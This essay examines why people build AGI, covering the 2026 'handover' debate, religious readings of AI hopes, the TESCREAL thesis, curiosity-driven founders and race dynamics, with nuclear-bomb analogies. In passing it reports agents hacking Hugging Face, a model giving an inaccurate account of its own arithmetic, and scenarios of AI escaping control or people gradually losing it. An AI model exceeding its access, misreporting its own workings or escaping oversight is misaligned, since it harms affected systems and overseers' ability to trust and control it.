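That question caused a public argument in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. They argue that people should drive less once the cars are safer than human drivers, and that once AI is better at preventing disasters, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical.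 Mills relied on anonymous sources for the employees' views. She also cited an old company slide, revealed in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Leaders at rival companies had already begun to object to such ideas. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called trading all control over the future for a cure for cancer "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

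Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as designing a drug. He often favours using AI for tasks, but he opposes letting it govern, even if that would be more efficient, for the same reason that he opposes autocracy.

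Some of Amodei's earlier remarks fit this distinction well. When he said in February that people would want to hand "life-critical" cases to AI, he may have meant only driving or surgery. But Mills also points to a passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* about a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. Amodei offered this only as one possibility and said the judgements could derive from human values, but deciding who gets what is still a large part of governing.

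In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds Amodei's reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Mowshowitz dates the slide to 2023 and doubts that the company had fully approved it. He is no more impressed by Amodei's rivals, who he thinks have no workable plan for staying in control of superintelligence. He considers every alternative to a handover worse, except not building superintelligence.

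Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, explains in *The Silent Consensus* how people could hand control to AI without anyone wanting that outcome. Suppose AI runs a company better than people can, and human managers only slow it down. The owners then have a strong incentive to step back, or competitors who do so will overtake them. If this happens across the economy, people lose control through a series of decisions that each made sense. Ball hates this prospect but says many people in AI regard it as inevitable, or can't describe a convincing alternative.

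If Ball is right, a researcher could sincerely want to cure disease and keep people in charge, yet still help build machines that make human control impossible. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* adds that a truly democratic process would start by deciding whether to build AGI at all, which Amodei and his competitors have already decided for everyone.

### Salvation by machine

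Some scholars think these hopes resemble religion. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. Believers feel alienated in the world, long for a new and heavenly one, and expect to receive purified bodies to live in there. He finds all three in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. Both men regard the human body as slow, forgetful and doomed, look forward to a virtual world of superhuman minds, and expect to enter it by uploading. The simulated copies of dead people they describe correspond to the resurrection. Kurzweil has called the work a "spiritual quest".

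Geraci is concerned that popular books with a religious structure influence how the public thinks about robots and which reasons for funding them seem convincing. His argument doesn't depend on whether the predictions are true. To support it, he compares the United States with Japan, where Shinto and Buddhist traditions allow natural and manufactured objects to be sacred. Priests there sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. Japanese writers on robotics often mention religion, but they don't usually promise an escape from the body. If the technology alone led people to make that promise, it should be as common in Japan as in the United States.

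Most singularitarians reject the comparison. Hughes quotes a list of differences that one of them had apparently added to Wikipedia: the singularity would have natural causes, its outcome is uncertain and depends on what people do, believers get no special privileges, and the expectation is based on evidence. The point about uncertainty is a good defense of Bostrom and Mironov, who both accept that AGI might kill everyone. It is a weaker defense of Moravec and Kurzweil, who treat the triumph of machine intelligence as inevitable. Hughes, himself a transhumanist, doubts the claim about privileges because, he says, most singularitarians expect that they and other well-connected technologists will be among the lucky ones.

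A simpler reply is that a prediction can resemble a religious one and still be true. The resemblance gives critics a reason to check whether believers' wishes have affected their judgement, but the likelihood of a cure for ageing depends on biology. Amodei seems to share some of Geraci's unease. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he complains about AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he calls it dangerous to see technological goals in religious terms.

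### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres make the stronger claim that a set of ideologies drives the race to build AGI. They call the set TESCREAL, after the initials of its seven movements. The first three are transhumanism, Extropianism and singularitarianism. Cosmism, in the modern form Goertzel promotes, is the hope that intelligence will spread through the universe. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well. Effective altruism is the effort to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority.

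Gebru and Torres published the argument in the journal First Monday in 2024. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, presents it in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind that goal to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children. They see the same ambition in plans to create superior beings, and the same habit of ranking people by intelligence. They also argue that anyone who expects trillions of happy future minds can easily dismiss harm to people alive today. As Globaia notes, the claim is about the ideologies behind the race, and many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

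The movements share people and institutions. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and later became a leading influence on longtermism. Yudkowsky started out in the Extropians' online discussions and founded the Singularity Institute and LessWrong. These circles also appear to have influenced the companies. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

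Hughes had already answered a similar charge about eugenics in 2012. He wrote that almost all transhumanists strongly defend reproductive freedom and regard selective breeding as a foolish distraction from genetic therapies that could be available to everyone. This is a good reply to the accusation that transhumanists share the eugenicists' goals, but they could still have inherited some of the eugenicists' attitudes. The biologist Julian Huxley, whom Hughes credits with coining the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Showing that such attitudes persist in AI labs would require evidence about the people who work there now, not just about the history of their ideas.

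In 2023, Hughes and Eli Sennesh called the thesis a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible beliefs. The bundle does include people who disagree sharply. Faggella wants to build a worthy successor to humanity, while Yudkowsky wants governments to ban the attempt. Torres and Gebru see such disputes as quarrels within one worldview, since both sides believe superintelligence will decide humanity's future. But a worldview that leads some people to build AGI and others to demand a ban can't by itself explain why companies are building it.

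Profit is a competing explanation, since someone who had never heard of the singularity could still pursue AGI for a share of what the world spends on wages. The TESCREAL thesis is most convincing for the years from about 2000 to 2015, when AGI research had few customers and depended on people who believed in it for other reasons. It explains much less about the data centres that large technology companies are building now, because expected sales are reason enough to build them.

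## Scientific curiosity as a reason to build AGI

Some researchers want to know what thinking is and believe that building a thinking machine is the best way to find out. Others find a hard problem, see a way to solve it and can't leave it alone. Neither motive requires a hope of getting rich or living forever. Lam would count both as puzzle motives, but someone who is curious about the mind needs an explanation at the end, while someone who only wanted to solve the problem can stop when the machine works.

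### Building a mind to understand one

Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs with Herbert Simon, spent his career on what he called "the quest for understanding the nature of the mind". Writing about himself in the third person, he said he seemed "quite incapable of imagining another". *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) traces his start in AI to a talk he heard in November 1954 about a program that recognised patterns. Newell had been studying how air-defence crews make decisions, but after the talk he wanted to put all his energy into simulating thought on a computer.

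Allen Newell designed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in symbolic logic, with Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw. It used rules of thumb to choose promising steps, because the three men thought people solved problems that way. According to the Psychology Wiki, Simon told a class in January 1956, "Over Christmas, Al Newell and I invented a thinking machine." At that point Simon had only worked through the program's steps by hand. It produced its first proof on a computer that August. Simon later wrote that they had "solved the venerable mind-body problem" by showing how a system made of matter could have the properties of mind.

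Newell, Shaw and Simon's conduct fits their stated motive. The chess program they wrote in 1957 and 1958 imitated human players and never played especially well. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they also set themselves a demanding standard, which was that a theory should predict how people perform on a task and identify the processes those people use and the mechanisms behind them.

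Curiosity about how the mind works leads naturally to general AI. People use the same mind for logic, chess and geometry, so a program that handles only logic leaves most of the mind unexplained. Newell and his colleagues built the General Problem Solver, which they hoped would model human behaviour across many kinds of task.

Geoffrey Hinton, who studied psychology before turning to AI, spent decades on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, partly because he wanted to know how brains learn. In 2023 he told MIT Technology Review that he suspected large models had a better way of learning than brains do, which would make them less useful as models of the brain. The large models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a brain, yet they held far more knowledge than any one person.

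### "Technically sweet"

Hinton has also given a simpler reason for his work. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a meeting at the Royal Society in London where he told Nick Bostrom that political systems would use AI "to terrorize people". When Bostrom asked why, in that case, he was doing the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, "but the truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

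He was echoing J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer made the remark at a 1954 hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance, though it is usually quoted without that context. Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), an edited transcript, shows that he was mainly discussing the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 a government committee he chaired had advised against an all-out effort to build it. He testified that the committee had objected because its members disliked the weapon, and not because they thought it was impossible to build.

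By early 1951 physicists knew much more about how to make a hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer said he could hardly imagine the General Advisory Committee taking the same tone in 1949 if it had known this. In his judgement, people who come across a "technically sweet" idea build it first and leave the argument over its use until it works. He said the same thing had happened with the atomic bomb.

If he was right, a promising design had weakened a moral objection without answering it. But he was guessing what the committee would have done, and he acknowledged that other members might disagree. He was also defending himself against suspicions about why he had opposed the bomb, so it helped him to say that a better design would have changed his advice.

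Hinton used Oppenheimer's line for years. When he left Google in May 2023, The New York Times reported that he no longer did (McNicoll, *Geoffrey Hinton*). He now regretted his life's work and, according to Fortune (2023), consoled himself with what he called "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

His forecast had also changed. At the Royal Society he had expected AI "no sooner than 2070", but by 2023 he thought it might be 20 years away or less. A researcher can more easily pursue an appealing problem when its worst consequences seem half a century away.

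### Three founders and a chess story

DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010, shows how curiosity mixes with other motives. Hassabis was a chess prodigy who helped to write a hit computer game as a teenager. His biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis's boss offered him more than $1 million in today's money to stay at the games company instead of going to Cambridge. Hassabis turned the offer down to study computer science. Giving up that much money is better evidence of his interests than anything he has said about them since.

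He later ran his own games company, which failed partly because he demanded more than its engineers could deliver. Then he took a doctorate in neuroscience, having decided that hand-written rules would never produce powerful AI. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine*, says he values knowledge for its own sake and wants to surpass Newton and Einstein at understanding reality.

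Hassabis sees AGI as a scientific instrument as well as an object of study. At the Royal Society, he described DeepMind's mission as "Step one, solve intelligence. Step two, use it to solve everything else." Someone who wants to understand the universe needs an AI that can make discoveries, even if nobody understands how the AI works.

The review also says that Hassabis identifies with Ender Wiggin, the child prodigy who saves humanity in the novel *Ender's Game*. millicosm's *Book Review*, which discusses the same biography, describes a third side of Hassabis, his love of winning. Hinton called him the only person he had met who was more competitive than Hinton himself.

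Legg had believed in AGI for longer than almost anyone in academic research, and had suggested the name for it around 2002. His 2008 doctoral thesis was called *Machine Super Intelligence*. With his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula that adds up how well an agent does in every environment a computer could simulate. Simpler environments get more weight, and each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves its weight. Nobody can calculate the total exactly. Under this definition, intelligence is a general property that humans happen to have. Legg also talked about radical life extension, a hope he shared with many singularitarians.

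Suleyman cared more about practical problems. According to millicosm, he talked to nurses and found that what they really needed was better pagers.

The company needed an investor who didn't expect a product soon, and London had few. In 2010 Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Hassabis knew that Thiel had been a strong chess player, so he talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight instead of describing his company. Thiel was intrigued and invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis pitched the company.

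Thiel's side invested about $2 million for half the company. Mallaby considers this an absurdly low price, but says Hassabis had no other backer willing to fund an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away. When Thiel's partners later asked what the product was, Hassabis would say he was working on the biggest invention in human history.

DeepMind therefore began with a scientist who wanted answers, a theorist who expected superintelligence and a co-founder who wanted to help hospitals. The idea had attracted their first investor partly because it was unfashionable. They could all support the same company because each of their aims seemed to require more capable AI.

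### Why DeepMind sold itself to Google

By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing. According to the LessWrong review, he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. That year Hinton's group produced AlexNet, a neural network that was far better than earlier programs at recognising images, and companies began competing for people who could build such systems. DeepMind's payroll was growing quickly, and Hassabis hated having to spend half his time raising money in California.

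In 2013 DeepMind published results from a single system that learned to play seven Atari games with no instruction except to improve its score. It beat every earlier program on six of them and surpassed human players on three. Buyers were already interested, and Elon Musk, who owned a small stake, had boasted about the company to Google co-founder Larry Page.

Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did. Over dinner, Hassabis tested Mark Zuckerberg by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was as enthusiastic about these as about AI, and Hassabis concluded that Zuckerberg didn't see why AI mattered more. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk didn't have the computers. Google had them, and it bought the company in early 2014 for £400 million, or about $658 million.

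According to The New Yorker, DeepMind's sale to Google came with two unusual conditions. Google could never use DeepMind's work for espionage or defence, and an ethics board would oversee the research as it came closer to AGI. These terms suggested at the time that Hassabis wanted more than a high price, though the companies later fell out over governance.

Hassabis may have refused Facebook's larger offer because he wanted computing power and time for science, or because he was competitive and wanted the best chance of building AGI first, which would have required the same computers. Accepting $658 million instead was also not much of a financial sacrifice. Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours, told an audience in 2026 that his subject's "primary motivation is scientific discovery" (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). But Hassabis was on stage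 with him at the time, and much of what is known about the founding comes from the founders' own memories.

### DeepSeek's claim to curiosity

Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in 2023, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr that year that the main reason for the company's work was curiosity about the limits of AI, although people might suspect a hidden commercial plan. He also hypothesized that human thought might consist largely of language, in which case a language model could become an AGI.

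Liang had the money to follow his curiosity. He had made it from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used AI to trade shares, and the fund paid for DeepSeek's research. In a second interview, in July 2024, he said he had no immediate plans to raise money and that his real difficulty was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China.

Much of what DeepSeek did next supports him. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through problems step by step, under a licence that let anyone use, copy or sell it. It also published a paper explaining the training method, followed by a longer account in Nature that September. A company trying to make as much money as possible from R1 would probably have kept more of this secret. In March 2025 DeepSeek estimated that it could in theory earn about $562,000 a day from its models while spending $87,000 a day on the chips that ran them. Its real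 revenue was much lower, partly because its website and app were free.

Motives other than curiosity could have produced the same behaviour. Free models attract users and recruits, and they press rivals to lower their prices. Liang said that sharing research earns respect and makes a company more attractive to talented people, which in Lam's terms is "ribbon". He also wanted China to contribute original ideas after years of following the West. DeepSeek kept its training data private, so outsiders could use its models but not fully repeat the experiment. Its conduct up to the end of 2025 is good evidence that quick profit was not Liang's main aim, but it isn't enough to distinguish curiosity from a desire for reputation or from national pride.

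### Can a working model explain intelligence?

Engineers can build a capable modern AI model without knowing how it works, which is a problem for people who want to understand the mind. They choose a network's structure and its training data, and a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) calls these numbers "inscrutable" in *Keep the Future Human*, and thinks researchers can interpret them little better than they could read thoughts by looking inside a brain.

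In October 2014, the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio predicted that machines would need at least another twenty years of basic research before they could describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a system that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio told The New Yorker that the system was only associating objects with words and didn't understand what it saw. Then he admitted that human intelligence might be the same thing, and asked, "How do you decide?" Google's system had disproved his prediction without explaining what understanding is.

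Some scientists find brute-force engineering an unsatisfying way to build AI. Mallaby reports that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's early work as an example of it. millicosm thinks Hassabis was never very interested in large language models, because improving them meant combining more tricks at a larger scale.

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained models work inside, can examine a finished network much more easily than a brain. They can record every unit, switch parts off and run the same input again. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small network that had learned to add numbers the way a clock does, where five hours after nine is two. They found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by combining rotations around a circle, a method nobody had programmed into it.

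Anthropic applied similar techniques to a commercial model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model added 36 and 59, one set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, not the steps the researchers had found. Their main technique gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

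So building a model first and explaining it later can work, at least in part. But the explanation is only of that model, whereas Newell wanted to explain people. He and Simon asked volunteers to think aloud and compared the recordings with their programs' steps. Until someone makes a similar comparison, we can't learn how people do arithmetic from how a small network does clock arithmetic.

The reply also supports studying existing models more than it supports building AGI, since those models contain much that researchers haven't explained, enough to fill a scientist's career. The best answer to this objection is that current models are still weak at some abilities, such as learning a new job over several months, and researchers can't study the mechanisms behind those abilities until they exist.

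### Curiosity and consequences

A more serious objection is that curiosity gives researchers no reason to stop when the work becomes dangerous. Oppenheimer's testimony gives this objection some support. He said that after October 1949, every report his committee wrote on the hydrogen bomb dealt with how to get on with the job and never mentioned the moral and political questions again. Curiosity may not be the only cause, since the committee had also stopped questioning the basic decisions it worked under. Aguirre finds a milder version in AI, where most researchers paid little attention to either benefits or dangers during the field's academic years. Baum's 2017 survey found that academic AGI projects tended not to work on safety.

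Curious people can still take precautions. Legg said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, and DeepMind asked for an ethics board while negotiating its sale. A scientist who wants to know how intelligence works also has no deadline, unlike an old person hoping for a cure for ageing, and could start with small, safe systems and accept a delay. Ambition makes the delay harder to accept, since most scientists would like to make the discovery themselves.

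Another defence is Hinton's "normal excuse". If someone else would have done the same work a month later, one researcher's decision to continue makes little difference. Oppenheimer's account of the hydrogen bomb shows where this argument fails. He told the hearing that the length of the delay had depended on invention, that Edward Teller was the principal inventor, and that without the good ideas of 1951 the United States would probably still not have had the weapon in 1954. The excuse suits a researcher who makes routine improvements better than it suits Hinton, whose ideas other people built on for decades.

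### From curiosity to product

Aguirre argues that curiosity no longer drives the field. Until about 2020, in his account, AI was largely an academic subject, and most of its researchers wanted to understand intelligence and recreate it in a machine. Within about five years it became an engineering and product business run by some of the world's largest companies. "Researchers, while relevant, are no longer in charge of the process," he writes. He notes that private investment in AI began to boom in 2018 and 2019, when it overtook public investment.

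Money and control clearly moved to companies, but Aguirre separates the two periods too sharply. Funders were already pushing AI towards useful applications in the 1970s, and Google bought DeepMind well before 2020. He is also campaigning to stop AGI, and a story in which corporations took over from idealistic scientists helps his case. He gives evidence about who pays and who decides, but less about individual researchers, who may be as curious as ever while working for a company that wants a product.

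Hassabis's career after the sale supports the part about control. In August 2026 he gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while continuing to lead Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to look for new medicines. Pichai and Hassabis, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, present the change as a chance for him to concentrate on the future of AGI and on curing disease. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with his thinking, who said that nobody had forced him out but that he had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive rather than a scientist.

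Google, meanwhile, was focusing on releasing AI products faster. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026), the company had recently disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins and won Hassabis a share of a Nobel Prize. Some of the team moved to other work at Google, and others left.

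## Short timelines and rivals as reasons to build AGI first

People who would prefer that nobody built AGI may still decide to build it if they think others will do so anyway. Hinton used that thought as a consolation after he had done his work, while people at several AI companies give it as a reason to continue. Written out, the argument is:

1. Someone will build AGI soon.
2. It matters a great deal who does.
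3. We would build it more safely than our rivals, or use it for better ends.
4. We should therefore build it first.

Anthropic has been unusually open about this reasoning. It calls its decision to develop a technology it considers dangerous "a calculated bet" in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, repeats a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic, including the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

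Founders of other labs had similar thoughts. In Persuasion's *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, Hassabis's biographer says that Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on safety. Musk and Altman then planned OpenAI as a safer rival to DeepMind, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't safe enough. Musk, who had been talking about his terror of AI since 2012, later started his own lab, xAI.

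### When joining the race lowers the risk

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises alone, because a new competitor changes the race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless lab would build AGI with a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe and a careful lab would do it with a 20 per cent chance. If the careful lab joins and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls from 30 to 25 per cent. But both labs now have a reason to hurry. If hurrying adds 5 percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the careful lab has achieved nothing by joining, and if it adds 8, the lab has made things worse. In general, joining helps only if

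*q* × (*r* − *c*) > *h*

where *q* is the careful lab's chance of finishing first, *r* and *c* are the risks with the careless and the careful lab, and *h* is the risk added by extra competition.

Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition leads every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. A defender of Anthropic could answer that the formula omits ways a careful lab can reduce the risk even if it loses, such as publishing safety research that its rivals use or lobbying for laws that bind them. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so people who already want to build AGI can easily assume values that favour joining.

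### The United States against China

Some in Washington make the same argument about countries instead of companies. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* reports that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, to race to advanced AI. It also reports that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. President Donald Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" in September 2026, as quoted in Savage Minds' *Tenants in a Digital Domain*.

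In this version, supporters of the third premise usually worry more about what an authoritarian government would do with AGI than about careless engineering. That gives them a reason to want an American lab to build AGI first, but no reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI.

La Nación's *Qué tienen en común la IA y el proyecto Manhattan* reports a US government estimate that the best Chinese models are about nine months behind American ones. American officials fear that slowing down would let China catch up. Chinese officials see American limits on chip exports as an attempt to keep China permanently behind, which gives them a reason to hurry too. But with a nine-month lead, American labs could spend six months on safety and still be ahead if Chinese labs kept to their present pace.

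### What a short timeline adds

A short timeline makes the first premise more convincing and makes the choice look like one between existing labs. If AGI is three years away, the likely builders are the few companies that already have the chips and the staff, whereas nobody could say who would build it in forty years, since new laws or discoveries might change the contest.

A short timeline also makes slower remedies look useless. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, and within a year the plan had failed. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did not open for signature until 1968. If negotiations over AGI also took 22 years, they could help if it arrives in 2060 but would finish too late if it arrives in 2029.

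But a short timeline leaves less time for safety research as well as for treaties, so it is just as good a reason to stop. The date is disputed, and even people who agree on it can draw opposite conclusions.

Short timelines also affect personal decisions. Mironov thinks people who care about humanity's future should work very hard now, because they may have only a few years to influence it. For people who care mostly about themselves, his advice depends on what they expect:

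- If AGI will kill everyone, they should enjoy life and save only a little for retirement.
- If it will bring utopia, they can more or less wait.
- If it will make human labour worthless and keep the owners of capital rich forever, they should earn as much as possible first.

Mironov admits that the last piece of advice is contested, because small savings may not matter and property rights may not survive. Most people are unsure which future to expect and would have to mix these strategies.

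The same thinking applies to study. Suppose a four-year degree costs $200,000 in fees and lost wages and raises a graduate's pay by $20,000 a year, so the graduate needs ten years of work to recover the cost. A student who expects AI to take over that work ten years from now would expect only six years of work after graduating, enough to recover $120,000. But if the forecast is wrong, someone who skipped the degree loses $20,000 a year for the rest of their career.

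Some people respond by moving to a lab. Joe Carlsmith spent nearly seven years at the funder Open Philanthropy, where his team investigated ideas summarized early on as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains that he was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

### What the makers of the atomic bomb thought

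The atomic bomb is the best-known precedent for building something dangerous before an enemy does. *Why would anyone build it?* (Tallarita, 2026) draws on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb to examine why scientists who understood its dangers kept working on it.

In a memorandum written in Britain in 1940, the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls gave the possibility of a German atomic bomb as a reason to build one. They expected the bomb to be practically impossible to resist, but also to kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use it. However, they considered it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing one. If Germany had the bomb or would get it, they wrote, no shelter would be good enough, and the most effective reply would be to threaten Germany with a similar weapon.

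Frisch and Peierls had taken a possible German atomic bomb as a working assumption. That was reasonable in 1940, when Britain was at war and couldn't check whether Germany was building one. But Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, while the Allied effort grew. The United States made a similar mistake between 1957 and 1962, when it rushed to build long-range missiles because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead.

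A rival's withdrawal doesn't always end a race. According to *Manhattan Trauma*, some scientists on the Manhattan Project learned that Hitler had given up on the bomb, which removed the reason most of them had joined. Almost all of them carried on. The bomb was a great technical challenge, and many expected it to give the United States a dominant position after the war. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, was the only one who resigned because Hitler had given up. He later won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work with Pugwash, a movement of scientists trying to reduce the danger of nuclear war.

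Rotblat's departure suggests asking anyone who says they are building AGI only because of a rival whether they would stop if the rival did. His colleagues started for defensive reasons, but by 1944 they had two more reasons to continue, an unsolved problem and a large organisation built around it. AI researchers have both, and many also own shares in their companies.

In 1969, James Chadwick, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering the neutron, recalled realising in the spring of 1941 that some country would build an atomic bomb sooner or later. He said he had taken sleeping pills every night since then. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project.

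Tallarita points out that if a bomb or a superintelligence is inevitable, there is little point in asking whether anyone should build it. He thinks superintelligence is extremely likely if technically possible, partly because countries treat such technologies as marks of power. He also admits that his own attitude is less rational. He has worried about AI since 2015, but the thought that it might kill everyone has not changed how he lives.

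### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference between a bomb and an AI is that a bomb doesn't act for itself. Frisch and Peierls wanted a bomb to deter Germany from using its own, which didn't require Britain to be first, only to have one in time. If the danger is an AI that escapes its makers' control, a second AI built in the same hurry could be another danger instead of a defence.

The US government also started the bomb project, ran it and controlled the technology afterwards, as Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* points out. Private companies are building AGI and selling the results to the public as they go. War on the Rocks notes that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful general-purpose tool that anyone can use.

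Scientists in 1940 could only guess what Germany was doing. AI labs can test their rivals' products on the day they come out, so the companies are plainly racing each other. Outsiders can learn much less about a government's plans from released models, so the belief that China is racing for superintelligence is more open to the kind of mistake the Allies made about Germany.

### Whether someone really will build it

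The first premise has some historical support. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, a LessWrong post, argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have arrived several years later, probably in several countries at once. On this view, a pause in AI would make little difference in the long run and might let several competitors reach the same point at the same time.

Still, several years is a long time for someone who expects AGI in three. In that time, researchers could improve safety methods or governments could agree on inspections. Ord (2022) also describes the scientific, engineering and political conditions needed to build the bomb, and gives many examples of countries that failed to meet them. The claim that someone will eventually build AGI is therefore easier to defend than the claim that someone will build it soon whatever we do, and the argument for racing depends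 on the second claim.

Governments could also make the premise false. *The Myth of Inevitability* (Rubenstein, 2026) argues that if Congress doesn't act on AI, individual US states have an opportunity and a moral duty to protect their citizens. La Nación reports that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. The bill copies its prison terms of up to twenty years from the penalties for developing nuclear weapons without permission. Such a law wouldn't bind China, but it would remove American labs' reason to race each other.

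Even some competitors have doubts. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving but also asked the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable.

### Whether the winner matters

The second premise depends on whether the winner could control what it built. If careful and careless labs would both lose control of a superintelligence, it hardly matters which finishes first. This is a particular problem for Anthropic because Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), says the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The premise could still hold if a careful lab would at least notice the danger and stop, but it would have to stop while its rivals continued.

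If whoever built AGI first could control it, the stakes would be political. Mironov argues that if someone is going to gamble on building AGI anyway, each ruler or chief executive would rather be the one to do it. An ambitious person and a public-spirited one would therefore both try to build it first, so their conduct wouldn't show which motive they had.

The third premise cannot be true of every lab, since they cannot all be the most responsible. People inside a company see its good intentions but can judge rivals only by their products and scandals. Some labs probably are more responsible than others, but a lab can be safer than its rivals and still not be safe enough. Benton accepts that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as OpenAI's in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, but he attributes this partly to luck.

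### A prediction that makes itself true

Another objection is that labs help create the race they cite as their reason for racing. If everyone who fears careless competitors starts a lab, there will be more competitors, and each will see the others as proof that someone will build AGI.

La Nación compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In this invented version, the numbers show how good Lab A considers each outcome:

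| | Lab B waits | Lab B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lab A waits | 8 | 2 |
| Lab A races | 10 | 4 |

Each lab does better by racing, no matter what the other does, so both race and score 4, although each would have scored 8 if both had waited.

This result depends on the score of 10 for racing alone. A lab whose leaders think AGI might kill everyone should score that outcome lower, because they would die too. If the score drops to 6, Lab A's best choice is to wait, provided it trusts Lab B to wait too. Each lab would then mainly need a way to check that the other is waiting.

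The labs reply similarly that a company that stops alone only leaves the field to less careful people, so restraint has to be shared. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to develop the technical means to slow down automated AI research. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*). But Benton says that companies that agreed to hold back together could face antitrust claims.

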